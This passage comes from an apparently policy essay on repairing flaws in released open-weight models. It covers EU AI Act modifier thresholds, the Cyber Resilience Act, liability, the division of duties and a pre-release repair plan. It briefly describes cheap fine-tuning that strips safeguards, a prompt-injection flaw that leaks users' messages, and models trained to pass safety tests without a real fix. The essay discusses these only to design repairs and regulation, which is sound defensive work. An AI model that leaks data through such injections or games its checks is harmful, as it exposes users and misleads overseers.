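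Training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less computation. A few hundred examples might contain 500,000 tokens, and training the same model on them would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one five-millionth of the threshold. A company can therefore remove every safeguard from a model and publish the result without reaching the threshold, while a company that adds a great deal of harmless new knowledge in Portuguese would reach it.

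The European Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes, since the one-third threshold is only indicative. That seems unlikely in practice, because the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only above the threshold. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

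The test's result can also depend on whether the developer disclosed its training compute. A modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a third of a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, that figure is 10²³ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². In the example, a modifier who used 5 × 10²² operations would be a provider if the developer had kept its training compute secret and the modifier couldn't estimate it, but not if the developer had published it. Developers can remove this uncertainty by publishing their training compute.

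A modifier who crosses the threshold normally must document only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross the threshold.

The purpose of a modified system can matter more than the amount of computing used to modify it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a person whose changes turn a system into a "high-risk" one may become its new provider, and the original provider may then have to support the new one. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a company that adapts a general chatbot to score CVs could acquire duties that a much larger fine-tune for writing poetry wouldn't bring. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August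 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, comes closer than the AI Act to imposing an ordinary duty to repair. It requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for a support period, generally at least five years. Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

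Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before September 11, 2026.

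Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the Act applies to software that runs on the user's side, not to software that the user only reaches over the internet. The Act would cover a downloadable email assistant with a model inside, and a flaw that lets an attacker make it forward private files would plausibly count as a vulnerability. Bad medical advice from the same assistant probably would not. It is unclear whether a file of weights on its own is a product under the Act, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that do nothing until a program reads them.

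The rules for free software are lighter. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidance of July 2026 exempts individual contributors and projects that make no money. An intermediate category, the "open-source software steward", covers organisations other than the manufacturer that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts the vLLM project, would probably qualify. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines.

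The main burden therefore falls on the company that sells a finished product. From December 2027, it must check the free components it uses and report any vulnerabilities it finds to their maintainers. If a model counts as a component, this is useful for open-weight models because it obliges some deployers to report vulnerabilities to the model's maintainers.

### Liability and licences

US federal law has no equivalent of these EU duties, so responsibility depends mostly on contracts and state liability law. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, offer a model "as is" and disclaim liability for harm it causes. The disclaimer can bind a deployer who accepted the licence, but it protects the developer much less against claims from bystanders who never accepted it. Courts may also refuse to apply it to gross negligence.

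An injured bystander would still have to show that the developer was careless or that the model was a defective product. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that company ran the service itself. A developer has a much better defence if it gave its weights away and two other companies then altered the model.

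Many US state courts recognise a duty to warn about a danger discovered after a sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US product law, makes this duty depend on whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether a warning can reach them, and whether the danger is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them. It does not generally require a recall unless the government orders one. If courts applied these rules to open-weight models, a developer with a list of downloaders could have a stronger duty to warn than one that had deliberately collected no names. Legislators could remove this incentive to avoid keeping records by requiring everyone who releases a large model to provide a basic warning channel.

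Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify how to divide the blame among developers, modifiers and users.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply security updates that were within its control, and can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The directive does not cover free software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

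A developer could also use the licence to ask users to install repairs. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. Such a term is hard to enforce against people the developer can't identify, and a new version may suit their work less well. The developer might also lose its exemption under the AI Act, since the Commission expects open-source licences to allow use without restrictions, apart from narrow ones such as proportionate safety terms.

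### Who should have to act

There is a good case for making the developer responsible for repairs after release. It knows what went into the training data and can often tell whether a reported failure is a quirk or a sign of a deeper problem. Few others can afford to retrain a large model. The developer also chose a form of release that can't be undone, knowing that flaws would turn up later, and it may have gained customers and reputation from that choice.

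Developers can object that an unlimited duty would be unfair and would discourage openness. A university group can't maintain a model for ten years, and no developer can take responsibility for every change that strangers make. These are good reasons to limit the duty by the developer's size and by time. Software companies already announce when they will stop supporting a version, and a model developer could do the same on the day of release. But these objections are weak against a duty to publish a warning, which takes very little work.

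Developers could also do much more to make later repair possible. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, but none mentioned staged release or any method of tracing models derived from the original. The developers may have done some of this without reporting it, but an undisclosed tracing method would be little help to someone modifying the model.

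The argument for making deployers responsible is that they control the running copy. A deployer decides whether the model can read email or send payments, and can switch the product off in minutes. It also sees the model's failures first and earns money from its use. But many deployers lack the expertise to judge a flaw in a model. The recruiter can't retrain the model and may depend on a software supplier even to learn of a problem.

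That objection applies more to repairing the model than to limiting the damage. A small business can require a person to approve each payment without knowing anything about neural networks. It seems fair to expect more of deployers that give the model more power, and to expect their suppliers to tell them which model they are using.

Others would divide the duty among several parties. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told 高 that a single clear line of responsibility for AI is hard to establish, and that technology suppliers, the companies that build the technology into products, and governments all have to share responsibility. This fits the way people make and use open models, but each party may wait for another to act, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in 1996.

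Shared duties work better if each party has a specific task and a deadline. The developer could be required to issue a warning within a few days of confirming a serious flaw. Hubs would post the warning on the model's page and on the pages of known models derived from it. Hosts would tell their customers and set a date for retiring the old version, and deployers would record whether they had replaced it, filtered it or accepted the risk. An injured person or a regulator could then find out which party had failed to do its task.

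*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes making access to a model depend on what it can do. Restricting the most dangerous models would avoid releasing copies that nobody can reach to repair, but it would also deny the weights to some of the researchers who find flaws. Restriction therefore makes most sense for abilities whose misuse no later repair could undo, and much less for an ordinary weakness such as prompt injection.

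### How much use a repair covers

Suppose a popular open-weight model has a flaw that lets hidden text in a document make the model reveal a user's earlier messages, and the developer publishes a corrected version. Suppose also that the developer serves 15% of the model's use, three large hosts together serve 50%, private copies of the original account for 25%, and modified versions account for 10%.

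The developer and the two largest hosts switch all their users to the corrected version within 30 days. Host C offers the new version but keeps the old one, and customers who account for half of its use stay on the old one. Deployers responsible for 40% of private use receive the warning, and half of them install the repair, which covers 20% of private use. Likewise, 20% of the use of modified versions moves to a repaired version.

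| Where the model runs | Share of all use | Repaired within 30 days | Use covered | Use still exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own service | 15% | All | 15% | 0% |
| Host A | 25% | All | 25% | 0% |
| Host B | 15% | All | 15% | 0% |
| Host C | 10% | Half | 5% | 5% |
| Private copies of the original | 25% | One fifth | 5% | 20% |
| Modified versions | 10% | One fifth | 2% | 8% |
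| Total | 100% | | 67% | 33% |

The developer directly controls only its own service, which accounts for 15% of use. The three hosts add 45 percentage points, and private deployers and modifiers add seven, although there may be thousands of them. The hub doesn't raise the total by deleting the old files, because running copies stay the same, but it stops new deployers from starting with the flawed version.

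Persuading Host C to retire the old version would raise coverage to 72%. So would getting the warning to 80% of private deployers instead of 40%, if half of those reached still acted on it. A few phone calls to one company would probably be much easier, so the developer should start with the hosts.

The share of use that gets repaired depends heavily on where people run the model. If 5% of use ran through the developer, 15% through hosts, 60% on private copies and 20% on modified versions, the same repair rates would cover only about 35% of use. A small model that runs on laptops could easily have a similar distribution.

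How much protection coverage gives also depends on the flaw. Here, the people running the model want the repair, so each new installation protects someone. If the flaw were a dangerous ability that the safeguards failed to contain, an attacker would keep the old copy, and moving 67% of use to a safer version would hardly hinder them.

### A repair plan to prepare before release

A developer can prepare most of a repair before it knows what the flaw will be. This is easiest before release, while the developer still holds every copy and still employs the people who trained the model.

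| Item | What to prepare | How to try it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact point | A monitored address, a person responsible for it, and emergency contacts at the hub and large hosts | Send a practice report on a Saturday and time the reply |
| Version record | A hash and signature for each file, the model's components, and known derived versions | Ask an outsider to identify a copy from its files |
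| Advisory | A template for the affected versions, failure rate, likely harm and immediate steps | See whether a deployer can follow it without help |
| Replacement | The saved training set-up, a budget for emergency retraining, and the compressed versions that hosts use | Publish a trivial update and time how long hosts take to adopt it |
| Filter | A small classifier that deployers can run beside the old weights | Measure the attacks it misses and the harmless requests it blocks |
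| Test for deployers | Harmless prompts that reveal the flaw, with a pass mark | Run it on a flawed copy, a repaired copy and a fine-tuned one |

The contact point should accept reports from anyone in the chain, including people who have only a modified version. A voluntary mailing list offered at download would help the developer warn users. Under the Commission's guidelines, demanding personal data in return for a model can count as charging for it, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. A developer that wants the open-source exemption should therefore keep the list separate from its marketing.

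For the version record, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends signed files and a "model bill of materials", which lists what went into a model. Signatures matter even more in an emergency, when deployers are in a hurry and an attacker could circulate a fake patch. The record should also give the date support ends.

Deployers can replace a model more easily if the new version differs as little as possible from the old one. A developer may prefer to include the repair in its next big release, which also changes the model's style and abilities, but a cautious deployer will delay installing that release, so it is better to also offer a version with only the repair. An adapter containing the repair could be quicker to install and might work on some modified models, though the developer would have to test it on each kind of modification.

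A hash can confirm that a deployer has the repaired files, but it can't show whether a modified model has been repaired, because that model's files differ anyway. Deployers of modified models need a test of behaviour. The developer can build one without publishing a working attack by making the hidden text ask for something harmless, such as writing a code word, instead of telling the model to reveal a user's messages. If the code word never appears in 300 varied trials, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate on that kind of text below about 1%. The developer should keep some of the wordings private and change the published ones from time to time, because a modifier could otherwise train a model to pass the test without fixing the weakness.
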